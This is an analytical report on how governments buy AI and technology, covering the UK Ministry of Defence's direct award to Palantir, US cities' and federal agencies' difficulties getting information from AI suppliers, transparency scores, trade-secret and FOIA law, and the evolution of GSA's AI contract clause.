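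In September 2026, Onwurah raised a further concern about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. He had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and meant to remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research. Her letter, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what assessment the government had made. The Procurement Act's conflict rules might not cover him, because they apply to people who can influence a particular purchase.

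### Palantir and the Ministry of Defence

The American company Palantir already had a three-year agreement with Britain's Ministry of Defence (MoD) when the government began discussing a new one. The MoD's *Palantir Technologies UK Ltd / UK MoD Enterprise Agreement* (2023) valued the existing agreement, which began in December 2022, at £75 million. The MoD had awarded it without competition.

On February 27, 2025, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, visited Palantir's showroom in Washington and met its chief executive, Alex Karp. Peter Mandelson, the British ambassador, went with him. Mandelson owned shares in Global Counsel, a lobbying firm whose clients included Palantir, and his office had arranged the visit, according to the Financial Times (2026).

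In September 2025 the defense secretary, John Healey, signed a strategic partnership with Palantir. The UK government's *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation* announced that the company would invest up to £1.5 billion in Britain and make London its European defense headquarters. The partnership would also identify opportunities with the British military worth up to £750 million over five years, whereas DSIT's memoranda contain no comparable figure.

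On December 17 the Ministry of Defence (MoD) announced that it intended to give Palantir a new three-year agreement worth £240.6 million, again without competition. Its transparency notice, *UK5* (2025), relies on two exceptions in the Act. One is that, for technical reasons, only Palantir could supply the software. The other is that a new supplier would cause disproportionate technical difficulties, because the MoD would have to rebuild its systems, get new security approvals and retrain its staff.

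Competitors had little time to object to the Ministry of Defence's agreement with Palantir. The standstill period, a pause before signing, was set at eight working days over Christmas (Ministry of Defence, *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement*, 2025). The MoD signed on December 30, the day the period ended (Ministry of Defence, *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement*, 2026).

#### What Parliament asked

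Members of Parliament questioned the defense minister Luke Pollard about the contract on February 10, 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Ministry of Defence*, 2026). James Cartlidge, a Conservative and former defense procurement minister, accepted that the MoD is right to buy many things from a single source, but asked whether Mandelson's firm and its client had benefited from access that British competitors lacked. Others asked whether anyone had taken minutes in Washington and whether Starmer had known about Palantir's link to Global Counsel.

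Pollard replied that Mandelson had no influence on the award and that Healey alone had made the decision. He referred questions about minutes to Downing Street. A Cabinet Office minister had already said in October that the government held no minutes because the visit "was not a formal meeting" (Parallel Parliament, *Palantir*, 2025). Another minister said in March that Starmer had listened to a short presentation, toured the premises and met staff (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The MoD later said it had found no formal correspondence with Global Counsel from Mandelson's time as ambassador (UK Parliament, *Global Counsel*, 2026).

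Pollard also said that no ministers or former officials with earlier links to Palantir took part in the award process, according to the UK Defence Journal's *MOD confirms Palantir contract was direct award*. No published evidence shows that the Washington visit affected the contract. But Pollard's denial about the final decision doesn't answer Cartlidge's question about access before it, and without minutes the government will find it hard to prove what the two sides discussed. Foxglove, a campaign group that opposes Palantir's public contracts, says the government refused its requests for records of the visit and the defense contract.

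Pollard told Parliament that the MoD had negotiated the September partnership "as part of the development of the new enterprise agreement". The MoD was therefore working out the new purchase with one company at least three months before the transparency notice. Pollard also listed the promised investment, the headquarters and a mentoring scheme for small British firms as gains from the deal. Other companies could have made their own offers if the MoD had held a competition.

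Section 16 did not cover any of this because the MoD planned no tender, but the conflict rules did, and the MoD confirmed in its notices that it had prepared a conflict assessment. An ambassador who arranges a meeting between the prime minister and a supplier may or may not be able to influence a purchase. But a reasonable person could at least suspect a conflict, and a parliamentary question about the visit was already on record in September 2025. The MoD should therefore have written down how it would show that no conflict existed. Publishing that part of the assessment would probably answer more questions than another ministerial denial.

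#### Whether the MoD had a choice

In a House of Lords debate also reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Ministry of Defence* (2026), the Conservative Baroness Goldie said she understood that British companies had been interested in bidding. She did not name them, and their interest does not prove that they could have replaced Palantir's software. Even if they could have, the second exception could justify the award if the cost of switching was disproportionate.

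The MoD could have tested both claims by publishing a voluntary engagement notice in early 2025, when it knew the old agreement would expire that year. Companies could have explained what they would replace, how long it would take and what it would cost. If none had a credible answer, the case for a direct award would have been stronger. National security might have limited what the MoD could publish, but the MoD did describe the technical problem in the transparency notice.

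Pollard said that the MoD takes supplier lock-in very seriously and that British defense data stays in the UK under its control. This protects the data but doesn't make the software around it cheaper to replace. The MoD gave the difficulty of leaving Palantir as a reason to stay without holding a competition, and an earlier agreement had involved no competition either. According to a Financial Times analysis reported in Fakti.bg's *British government paid Palantir $247 million more than published contracts*, more than 80% of the MoD's payments to Palantir in the decade to March 2026 were for contracts awarded without competitive bidding.

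Palantir's work for other public bodies often began with a very cheap offer. *Palantir's UK Troubles Expose the Limits of 'Free' Tech Deals* (Dark, 2026) traces the company's £330 million contract with the National Health Service (NHS) to a £1 contract during the pandemic. Palantir also provided a free system for housing Ukrainian refugees, then charged more than £10 million within two years. Dark campaigns against Palantir, but in 2023 the government's chief commercial officer also called using free or nominal offers to gain a foothold "contrary to the principles of public procurement". A free pilot under a memorandum carries the same risk, especially if nobody records what the company learned.

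Palantir defends its contracts by pointing to results. Karp called the 2025 partnership a sign of Palantir's deep commitment to Britain. In May 2026, London's mayor blocked a £50 million police contract because of procurement failings. Louis Mosley, Palantir's UK head, accused him of "putting politics over public safety", and the company took legal action. Tom Watson, a senior vice president, said in November that Palantir was proud of helping the NHS perform more operations and cut waiting times for cancer diagnoses, according to The New Arab's *UK says to end Palantir health service contract in 2029*.

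The NHS has decided to let that contract end in March 2029. It plans to start looking for a replacement in the second half of 2027 and expects the process to take about 18 months. The MoD's agreement ends the same month, so the MoD should probably also start talking to other suppliers in 2027 if it wants a real competition next time.

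## What AI suppliers withhold from public buyers

The rules on early talks govern what officials may ask a supplier, but they mostly don't oblige the supplier to answer. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 19 employees of seven US cities about how they buy AI. The employees told many more stories of uncooperative suppliers than of helpful ones.

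### What seven cities asked

The interviews took place between December 2023 and June 2024 and lasted 60 to 90 minutes each. The researchers asked employees, most of whom worked in IT or innovation departments, to describe a typical AI purchase and how it differed from buying other technology. The researchers also read the cities' procurement handbooks, AI policies and contract templates where they could get them.

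Cities that had begun asking suppliers about AI often borrowed their questions from the GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments with more than 150 member agencies at its public launch in March 2024. In its AI FactSheet, the coalition asks suppliers what data they trained the system on, how they tested it, how it scored, and what they did to make it fair, robust and explainable.

Suppliers often declined to fill in the form or answer similar questions in a solicitation, citing intellectual property. They withheld model weights and training data, as most developers would. But some also refused to say whether the training data contained copyrighted material, whether they would train their models on the city's data, or how accuracy varied between demographic groups. If a city doesn't know whether a supplier will train on its data, it can't tell residents what will happen to their calls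 and letters.

Only two or three of the people Johnson and colleagues interviewed reported each of these last three refusals, and none of the interviewees were suppliers. The study is good evidence that such refusals happen, but it doesn't establish how common they are. The sample also leans toward large cities, and smaller ones probably have even less bargaining power.

Some suppliers were open. One that sold autonomous drones told a city where its technology was inaccurate, and the city wrote its usage policy to keep the drones out of those places. An IT director whom the researchers call Rebecca turned down a product after the supplier told her that basic performance information was proprietary. She could refuse because her city required AI reviews. In other cities reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead although the supplier had not met the city's standards.

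Cities also lacked information that nobody had refused to give them. One team bought a chatbot without discussing with the supplier that it might give wrong answers. A privacy specialist said that her department asked suppliers for figures such as R-squared, a measure of how much of the variation in outcomes a model explains, but didn't know what value was good enough. Suppliers calculated their scores on their own private data, so staff couldn't compare products. A law that forced suppliers to answer wouldn't help this department much unless somebody could interpret the answers.

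Some cities discovered only after signing a contract that they lacked information they needed. The supplier of a gunshot detection system did not share performance evaluations or explain how to conduct them, so the city's staff had to devise their own measures. Other suppliers refused to hand over data they had collected on city employees or residents. Cities seldom renegotiated their contracts, so the questions they ask before signing are especially important.

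### Purchases that bypass the questions

A fact sheet is useful only if the city has a chance to send it. Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities most often acquire AI without a formal competition. An employee may pay for a cheap subscription with a city purchasing card, sign up for a free tool or accept a donation. A department may also join a contract that another government has negotiated. In most of these cases, the city accepts the supplier's terms unchanged.

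Cities set cost thresholds so they don't have to hold a competition for small, low-risk purchases like pencils, but an AI tool can be risky even when it is free. An employee in one city used a free transcription tool that could have exposed residents' information to a company that might train its models on it. The IT leader who described this said his department often learned of small purchases only after colleagues had made them. In another interview, an employee said that, to their knowledge, the city had never bought anything related to AI, but their colleagues said it had.

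Suppliers also add AI to software that cities already use. Six interviewees described trouble switching off these features. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker, but few cities could give up their main office software so easily.

Some cities have closed part of this gap. One sends anything involving a company, including donations, through a central review. Another built its AI review into the online purchasing system staff already used, so the reviewers expect to notice most new systems. One interviewee said a low-risk tool could get through such a review by the next day. These reviews still depend on employees to report what they use, and an employee with a free account on a personal phone may not think of it as a purchase.

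### What federal agencies told the GAO

Federal officials described different problems. For GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), auditors reviewed 13 AI acquisitions at the Defense Department, DHS, GSA and the VA, which together involved 44 contracts and agreements. They also interviewed Commerce Department officials. The difficulties that officials raised fell into six areas:

- access to technical experts
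- rights to data and intellectual property
- slow purchasing procedures
- requirements and contract terms
- testing
- pricing

Suppliers' refusal to answer questions is not on the list. Suppliers may treat federal agencies better than cities because the agencies are bigger customers. But GAO chose its cases for variety, so they don't represent federal purchases as a whole. Officials who don't ask about test results also have no refusal to report. VA officials buying a system to help assess benefit claims said they struggled to write good criteria for judging bids because they lacked technical expertise, so they may not have known which refusals would matter.

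Officials at all five agencies found it hard to understand how suppliers price AI licenses and services, which was the problem most similar to the cities' complaints. The Army rejected a proposal for targeting software that would have cost about $300,000 per combat vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in licensing fees.

In other cases, the agency had not asked for something in time. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) could not share one model's assessments of disaster damage with state and federal partners because it had not obtained the rights when it awarded the contract. For another tool, FEMA used an existing contract to meet a deadline and then could not require the supplier to test the tool after the award. Cities have the same problem when they join another government's contract.

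Another agency's written account of how a model failed may be more useful than anything the supplier would disclose, but agencies rarely write down what they find. FEMA staff noticed that the damage model had trouble distinguishing types of dwellings, and they expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They did not document either point, so colleagues elsewhere could not benefit. GAO recommended that the four agencies collect such lessons and put them in a shared repository. All four agreed, although GAO still lists its recommendations to GSA and the VA as open.

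### What developers publish

Before contacting anyone, a buyer can read what developers have made public, though most large developers have disclosed little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 kinds of information about their main models, from data sources to usage policies, with one point for each adequate disclosure. The average score was about 41 out of 100. The table gives individual scores, most of them as AIgazine reported them. Mistral's is calculated from the average.

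| Developer | Score out of 100 | Did it prepare its own report? |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Yes |
| Writer | 72 | Yes |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 46 | No |
| Google | 41 | Yes |
| Amazon | 39 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 35 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 32 | No |
| Meta | 31 | Yes |
| Alibaba | 26 | No |
| Mistral | 18 | No |
| Midjourney | 14 | No |
| xAI | 14 | No |

The average was 58 in 2024, but the drop since then overstates how much less companies disclosed. The researchers replaced 55 of the 100 items and made some of the others stricter, so a company could lose points without hiding anything new. Some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

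Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Microsoft, Nvidia and Cohere were among those that declined. One company told the researchers its team was too busy, and another said this sort of transparency doesn't suit a company that sells to businesses. The second reason is hard to accept, because the three highest-scoring companies all sell mainly to businesses.

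Six developers, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, scored zero for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. An office that wants help with billing questions can manage without those facts. The office has more reason to worry that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions used to test the model. If they overlap, a high test score may reflect memorization, and the buyer can't tell from the published score.

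The index measures what a company tells the public, so a company with a low score may still tell a customer more in private. The scores also partly reflect effort, since discussions with the companies raised them by almost 10 points on average. A high score does not show whether the model is good at medical billing.

### The law behind a refusal

In US law, information is generally a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. Training methods and unpublished test results can both qualify. The law protects the owner against people who steal or leak the secret, but it doesn't stop the owner from telling a customer. A secret shared under a confidentiality agreement usually remains a trade secret. If a supplier says its error rates are proprietary, the buyer therefore has a reason to keep them confidential, but the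 supplier can still share them.

Suppliers have reason to worry about where the information goes next. If a developer gives the HHS office a table of its model's mistakes on billing questions by type of clinic, a reporter could request the table under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from someone else.

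The Supreme Court made this exemption easier to use in 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. A newspaper had asked for data on food stamp sales at individual stores. The court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner actually and customarily keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The government no longer has to show that release would cause substantial competitive harm. But under a 2016 amendment, an agency can withhold such information only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids release.

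HHS would normally tell the developer about the reporter's request and let it object. The developer could ask a court to block the release if HHS decided to release the table, and the reporter could sue if HHS withheld it. The table would probably be exempt from disclosure if the developer had never published it and HHS had promised to keep it private.

Exemption 4 generally doesn't protect information that the government produced itself, unless releasing it would reveal what the supplier provided in confidence. An office that runs its own test may therefore be able to share the results with other agencies and the public.

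Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who leaks trade secrets or certain other business information must be fired and can face a fine and up to a year in prison. This gives a developer good reason to trust federal officials, but the Act doesn't cover city employees. Cities follow state public records laws, which have their own exemptions for trade secrets. A supplier that sells to cities in 30 states can't easily predict what each city might have to release, so some of its caution is understandable.

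A non-disclosure agreement can bind people whom criminal law may not cover, such as an outside expert who helps a city judge bids. It can specify who will see the information, for what purpose and for how long. A public body can't use the agreement to avoid its duties under a public records law, although the agreement may help show that the body promised to keep the information private. The buyer should check that it doesn't give up too many of its own rights. For example, if the agreement makes a city's own test results confidential, the city can't warn its neighbors about a product that failed.

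### Disputes over confidentiality markings

Suppliers usually mark the pages they want the government to protect, and a cautious company may mark nearly everything. The current federal rule refers contracting officers who doubt a marking to a procedure for technical data that contractors deliver, which doesn't fit bids well. In June 2026, the FAR Council proposed a separate procedure for bids and for the government's own source selection information. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, it would work as follows:

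1. A contracting officer who thinks a marking is improper notifies the supplier in writing.
2. The supplier gets up to 60 days to justify the marking. If it doesn't respond, the government can ignore the marking.
3. If the supplier responds with a justification, the officer must consider it. An officer who is persuaded confirms this in writing.
4. An officer who still disagrees must get the agreement of someone one level higher and send the supplier a written decision.
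5. The supplier can challenge the decision, and the government must respect the marking until the dispute is finally resolved.

The procedure protects suppliers well, because an official must settle any dispute over a marking before removing it. It does much less to discourage excessive marking. Suppose a bidder marks its whole technical proposal confidential, and an official wants to share the proposal's description of the model with another agency. If the same description is on the bidder's website, the official can copy it from there. If it is neither public nor sensitive, clearing it may take two months or more. Few officials will bother, so the supplier loses little by marking too much.

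Greenberg Traurig advises contractors to tie each marking to a legally protected category rather than label broad sections as proprietary. An agency could encourage this by asking each supplier for two versions of a document, one complete and one that the agency may share. The supplier would then have to decide what is secret while it still wants the agency's business.

### Is an answer to an RFI as safe as a bid?

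A developer that answers a request for information generally gets less protection from disclosure than one that submits a bid. Both can rely on Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act, but procurement laws mainly protect bids.

| Protection | Bid | Answer to an RFI |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement Integrity Act | Protects prices and properly marked secrets until the award | Doubtful, because the developer may not have sent it in connection with a bid |
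| Statute that keeps proposals out of FOIA releases | Applies to competitive proposals, except for parts that the contract incorporates | Does not apply, because the developer was not responding to a solicitation |
| FOIA Exemption 4 | Applies if the information is confidential | Applies on the same test |
| Trade Secrets Act | Applies | Applies |
| Proposed procedure for markings | Applies | As doubtful as under the Procurement Integrity Act |

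The FOIA statute in the second row covers a competitive proposal as a whole, so the agency doesn't have to decide page by page what is confidential. PolicyRisk's *Feds Launch Revolutionary Acquisition Rule Cleanup* reports that under the June proposal this protection would remain in place despite any dispute over markings. A developer that answered an RFI would instead have to rely on Exemption 4 for each piece of information.

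An agency can encourage developers to withhold less by saying in the request for information (RFI) that it will keep marked answers confidential and by naming any contractors who will read them. It should also explain what it will do if an answer contains a fact that every bidder needs. Even so, a developer would be wise to save its most sensitive material for the bid. The agency usually loses little as a result, since at the research stage it may ask only for the minimum it needs.

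### When secrecy is justified

Developers have good reason to withhold some information even from a trustworthy buyer. A thief who copied a model's weights could run the model without paying for it and remove its safeguards. An exact description of the filters that block dangerous requests would help people get around them, and a list of unrepaired security flaws would help attackers. A developer may also have promised confidentiality to the companies that license data to it. Test questions, such as those in the HHS benchmark, also need to stay secret.

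An error rate doesn't help anyone copy a model or attack it, so those concerns don't explain why a supplier would refuse to tell a city how often its model gets the city's kind of question wrong. Disclosing the rate might help a competitor win the sale, but only because buyers want to know it. Copyright is a harder case, because a developer with lawsuits pending has an understandable reason to say little about its training data, but its customers may bear some of the risk if it loses.

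When a supplier withholds information, the buyer can ask what harm disclosure would lead to and who would cause it. The buyer can then offer to accept the information in a form that avoids the harm. A supplier worried about competitors might give a range instead of an exact score, and one worried about leaks might let an official read a document without taking a copy. If the supplier rejects every such offer, its stated reason probably isn't the real one.

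When a supplier withholds information, the buyer can also ask for a promise instead. A supplier that won't describe its training data could agree to pay the costs if a copyright owner sues the city. One that won't reveal its accuracy could agree to be paid only after the model reaches a minimum score on the city's own test, which should carry little risk for a supplier that trusts its product. Refusal is weaker evidence of a problem when it comes from a small company that one lawsuit could bankrupt, or from a very large one that offers every city the same terms.

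Asking several suppliers the same question helps a public buyer judge a claim of secrecy. If two answer and a third calls the information secret, the third should explain why its position is different. The comparison has limits, since a developer whose main advantage is its training method has more to lose from describing it than IBM does.

Sometimes the supplier doesn't know the answer. A company that builds its product on another developer's model may not know what data the model was trained on. The transparency index gives credit to developers who admit they lack a piece of information and name the company that has it, and buyers could give suppliers the same credit. A supplier that never measured accuracy by language group may also call the results proprietary because that is less embarrassing than admitting they don't exist. Buyers can often find out whether the test was run by asking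 when it took place and how many cases it covered.

### Fact sheets and tests on the buyer's own data

A standard fact sheet such as the GovAI Coalition's is the easiest way to learn more. It lists questions for staff to ask, puts the answers in a common format and creates a written record. If a supplier claims 94% accuracy on the sheet, the city can attach the sheet to the contract and hold the supplier to the claim. Federal buyers of language models must already request a model card, which contains some of the same information.

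A fact sheet can't show whether the answers are true or whether 94% is good enough. The supplier may have chosen easy questions. The coalition lets each city decide what levels are acceptable, which respects local differences but doesn't help a city that has nobody to make that decision. The coalition could publish some thresholds that members have used for common purchases, such as a chatbot for residents' questions, and explain how they turned out.

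A test on the buyer's own data is usually more informative. According to GAO, OMB guidance tells agencies to test AI before they award a contract. For an independent evaluation, they should use data that the supplier can't access and that closely resembles what the system will handle. Without access to the training data or the weights, the HHS office could use such a test to see how well the model answers the questions its clinics send, including the badly worded ones.

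A small test can miss serious problems. Suppose a government office asks a model 200 questions and finds no dangerous mistakes. A model that made such mistakes on 1.5% of questions would still have about a 5% chance (0.985²⁰⁰) of making none in the test, so the office can't confidently rule out an error rate just below 1.5%. If clinics sent the model 40,000 questions a year, that rate would mean about 600 dangerous mistakes. The office would learn even less about a small group of users if only 10 of the 200 questions concerned them.

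The supplier may also see the test questions. When a model runs on its developer's servers, every question passes through those servers, so the developer could store the questions and train on them. The office can forbid this in the trial agreement, but writing new questions for each round would be safer. It should also repeat the test after any major update to the model.

Public buyers can also have trouble getting access to a system before they buy it. The cities in Johnson and colleagues' study had to sign a contract before they could try systems behind a paywall. Officials on Maven, a Defense Department program that uses AI to identify potential targets in imagery, dealt with this by awarding fairly small contracts to several suppliers and testing their products before committing to larger purchases. A small city could share the cost of testing with other cities, as long as each adds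 enough of its own cases to the test.

### Secure rooms and outside testers

If a supplier says it fears leaks, a buyer could offer to send an expert to read the sensitive records in a secure room, on a computer with no internet connection, without taking copies. Courts use similar arrangements when one company has to show another its source code in a lawsuit. The expert could check how the supplier chose the test questions, whether it left out bad runs, and whether its summary matches the full results.

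The expert sees only what the supplier provides and may not know what is missing. Reading documents won't show how the model will respond to the city's own questions, and neither will looking at the weights, which are billions of numbers with no obvious meaning. The expert may be unable to tell the city's managers exactly what was wrong, and, having seen one developer's secrets, may be unable to advise on its competitors' bids. This kind of review is more trouble than it's worth for a writing assistant, but it might be reasonable for a system that helps decide who gets benefits.

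A third party can examine the system and report only its conclusions. Several city employees wanted this, for instance as a certificate, because they lacked the skills to judge products themselves. One good examination could serve hundreds of cities, and the supplier would have to trust only one outsider with its secrets. An outside tester can also get access that an ordinary buyer wouldn't, as when government testing bodies study models with reduced safeguards.

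A certificate's value depends on the test behind it, and officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops technical standards, told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests do not yet exist. Two certifiers could reach different conclusions about the same product, and a buyer who saw only the conclusions wouldn't know why. A product that passed a general test might also still fail on California's food aid rules.

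If the supplier chooses and pays the tester, the tester has a reason to please it, much like a contractor with impaired objectivity. Cities could avoid this by paying into a common fund and choosing the tester together, but they would still need the supplier's permission to look inside the system, which they could make a condition of bidding. A useful certificate would state the model version, the date, the tests, the pass mark, who paid, and whether the supplier could block publication. A supplier can allow all of that without revealing how it built the model.

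## The US General Services Administration's AI clause and discount deals

A supplier that refuses the General Services Administration (GSA) could lose far more sales than one that refuses to answer a single city's questions, because agencies across the US government order from contracts that GSA has negotiated. GSA used this position to negotiate directly with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in August 2025 it announced deals that gave agencies the companies' AI tools for $1. In March 2026 it took a very different approach and published draft contract terms for AI for public comment.

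### What agencies should ask for before they buy

Two OMB memos from 2025 cover the preparation. One of them, M-25-22, applies to AI purchases in general. McCarter & English's *Flag On The Field* (2026) says the memo encourages agencies to buy AI developed in the United States and to judge suppliers by measured performance, including after the award. Agencies should also keep enough rights to their own data to avoid lock-in. The law firm expects suppliers to negotiate over error rates, known limits and uses of data. The HHS office with the billing questions would therefore benefit from deciding what error rate it can accept before it invites bids.

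OMB's memo on unbiased AI principles, M-26-04, applies mainly to language models. In it, OMB lists the documents that agencies must request from bidders, such as the model card, and advises agencies against demanding model weights.

M-26-04 also covers existing contracts. Where practicable, agencies must add the principles to a contract before using an option to extend it. This is a good time to ask for a missing model card, because the developer wants the extension. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report answers that break the principles.

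Neither memo binds a supplier until an agency writes the memo's requirements into a contract, as James Goodwin and Arvind Salem point out in the Yale Journal on Regulation's *FAR from the APA*. GSA's clause could add those requirements to many contracts at once.

### From the first draft to the final clause

GSA posted the first draft of clause 552.239-7001 on March 6, 2026. It planned to add the clause during a routine update of its Schedule contracts, the standing contracts agencies use to order commercial products. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) warned suppliers that they had only two weeks to comment. GSA then postponed the clause to a later update and extended the deadline to April 3, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026).

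GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) banned foreign AI, including foreign components. It gave the government a license to use a system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing work because of the supplier's policies. GSA released the draft shortly after the government publicly broke with Anthropic, mainly over permitted uses.

On June 17 GSA published a revised draft of the clause in the Federal Register and took comments until August 3. The new version covered only language models and dropped the ban on foreign components. PSC, an association of government contractors, welcomed a narrower license for the government but still wanted a clearer scope and a phased start (PSC 2026).

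GSA also held a listening session on July 14 at George Washington University's law school. Contracting experts and AI companies at the session said the revised draft was too vague and did not follow commercial contracting standards, FedScoop reported. GSA had received more than 75 comments by the August deadline.

GSA issued the final text of the clause on September 28 as a class deviation, which lets the agency use new rules before a formal rulemaking. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the clause took effect on October 19 for new GSA solicitations, and that contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. The clause applies when a language model is a "material feature" of what the government is buying and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. A contractor that uses a chatbot only for back-office work is generally exempt.

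### How the wording changed

Many of the changes match requests that companies and other groups had made. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal suppliers, proposed new wording for the June draft almost paragraph by paragraph in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Nvidia, Palantir and Microsoft focused their comments on models made by other companies.

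| Subject | Earlier wording | Final clause | Who objected to the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the system reached an answer | March: it "must summarize intermediary steps", explain its choice of model and give "complete source attribution" | A summary of the steps the system records, with no explanation of the model's internal reasoning | The Coalition |
| Neutrality | June: the model "must be a neutral, nonpartisan tool" | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritize accuracy and objectivity | The Coalition and four civil society groups |
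| Models made by other companies | June: "due diligence" in overseeing every developer, operator, integrator and service provider | "Best efforts" to vet subcontractors; duties pass down only to those that handle government data | Nvidia, Palantir and the Coalition |

#### Disclosure about the model

Suppose the HHS office buys an assistant that searches federal billing rules, sends the question to one of several models and drafts a reply. Under the March wording, the office would have seen a summary of each step, the reason for choosing that model, and links to the rules with relevant excerpts. The Coalition objected that most contractors build on someone else's model and can't make its developer disclose this much.

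Under the final clause, the system must make its summary available through any user interface and in an audit trail. But a system that records few steps will have little to summarize. The change is partly justified because a model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong. Links to sources don't have that problem, so an office that needs them should ask for them in its solicitation.

Agencies can also request documents, but even the March draft limited this right to "existing commercial documentation", such as system cards, test methods and known biases. GSA added an exception for trade secrets in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The Coalition then asked GSA to require only documents the contractor has, and to accept whatever the model's developer makes available commercially. A right to existing documents can't help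 much when the developer has never run the test the agency cares about.

The drafts also set disclosure deadlines too late to inform a purchase. Under the March draft, contractors had to name the AI systems they used within 30 days after the award, unless the contracting officer asked sooner. Under the June draft, they had 120 days from the start of work if the contract gave no date. An agency that wants to know which model it is buying should ask during the competition, when it requests the documents on OMB's list.

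#### Neutrality

The neutrality rule became stricter before GSA weakened it. In March, contractors had to make "commercial efforts" to keep a system neutral, and in June they had to "ensure" it. The Coalition replied that nobody has an objective test for "ideological dogmas" and that no current model can guarantee truthful answers. It suggested a standard of "commercially reasonable efforts", which is close to the final wording. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Democracy & Technology and two other groups also criticized the rule in a joint letter.

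GSA removed most of this language, and Jessica Tillipman responded, "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). GSA could not drop the subject entirely because an executive order requires agencies to buy only models that follow the principles. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". EFF's legal director, Corynne McSherry, said she did not know exactly what that means, and a supplier preparing for such a test would have the same difficulty.

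Some changes favored the government. The June draft let it suspend a model until the supplier had fixed the model's performance problems. The final clause lets it suspend a model "at any time", according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. But GSA capped what a supplier owes for the cost of removing a system after a termination for cause at 25% of the affected order, which would be $500,000 on a $2 million order. The June draft had left each contracting officer to set the percentage, which made the risk hard to price, and the Coalition had asked for a standard limit.

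#### Models made by other companies

Many companies that sell AI to agencies run a model that another company developed, sometimes an open-weight model that anyone can download. The June draft would have passed duties to the developer of such a model even if it had no relationship with the government and never received its data. Nvidia argued that duties "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". Palantir worried instead that a platform provider would have to answer for a model it didn't control. It urged GSA to withdraw the rule and said the agency had no authority to issue it.

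The final clause largely adopts Nvidia's principle. It also gives the Coalition part of what it wanted by letting contractors use a subcontractor's written assurances and existing security certifications to show that they vetted it. But contractors remain responsible for meeting the clause even when they don't control the underlying model (Legal 500, *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause*, 2026), so Palantir's objection is still partly valid.

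GSA also disappointed defenders of open-weight models. Contractors don't have to pass down the clause's rules on foreign control for fully open models, whose developers publish the architecture, code and data as well as the weights. This exception doesn't cover models released with only their weights. More than 230 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, had signed a letter in July urging the government to protect open-weight models.

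### Did the consultation prevent favoritism?

Public comments let outsiders compare what each company requested with what it got, and the comparison shows little sign that GSA favored one supplier. Nvidia won its argument about data but lost part of its argument about open models. The Coalition won better protection for technology that suppliers had already developed, but the clause still overrides the suppliers' standard commercial terms, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). Palantir did not get the withdrawal it wanted.

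Tillipman, who does not represent a supplier, also seems to have changed the text. Both drafts treated technical data as the government's if it contained "government usage context", but FedScoop describes the definition of that phrase as new in the final clause. At the July session she proposed a test with three questions: whether the information comes from government use of the model, whether it reveals how the government operates, and whether somebody could work that out from many records together, even if no single record reveals it.

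The final definition is very similar. It gives the agency a basis for treating patterns in officials' questions as its own data, which could reduce the risk that a cloud company will exploit what it learns from hosting a rival's model.

The consultation was less balanced between suppliers and buyers. Suppliers and civil society groups both opposed the neutrality rule, and GSA cut most of it. On disclosure, where suppliers' and buyers' interests differ most, the main changes favored suppliers. This may have been sensible, because contractors can't disclose information they don't have. But the revisions did little to help contracting officers who need better evidence about a model.

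Commenting on such a technical clause also takes time and legal help. GSA first allowed two weeks in March, which suited organizations that already followed the agency closely. PSC filed comments by that deadline, while *Comments on Proposed GSAR Clause 552.239-7001, Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), from the technology trade group TechNet, arrived on the last day of the extension. Small companies could take part through an association such as the Coalition, which has some as members. But a newcomer with no association would have found it hard to notice the draft, understand nine pages of terms and reply in two weeks.

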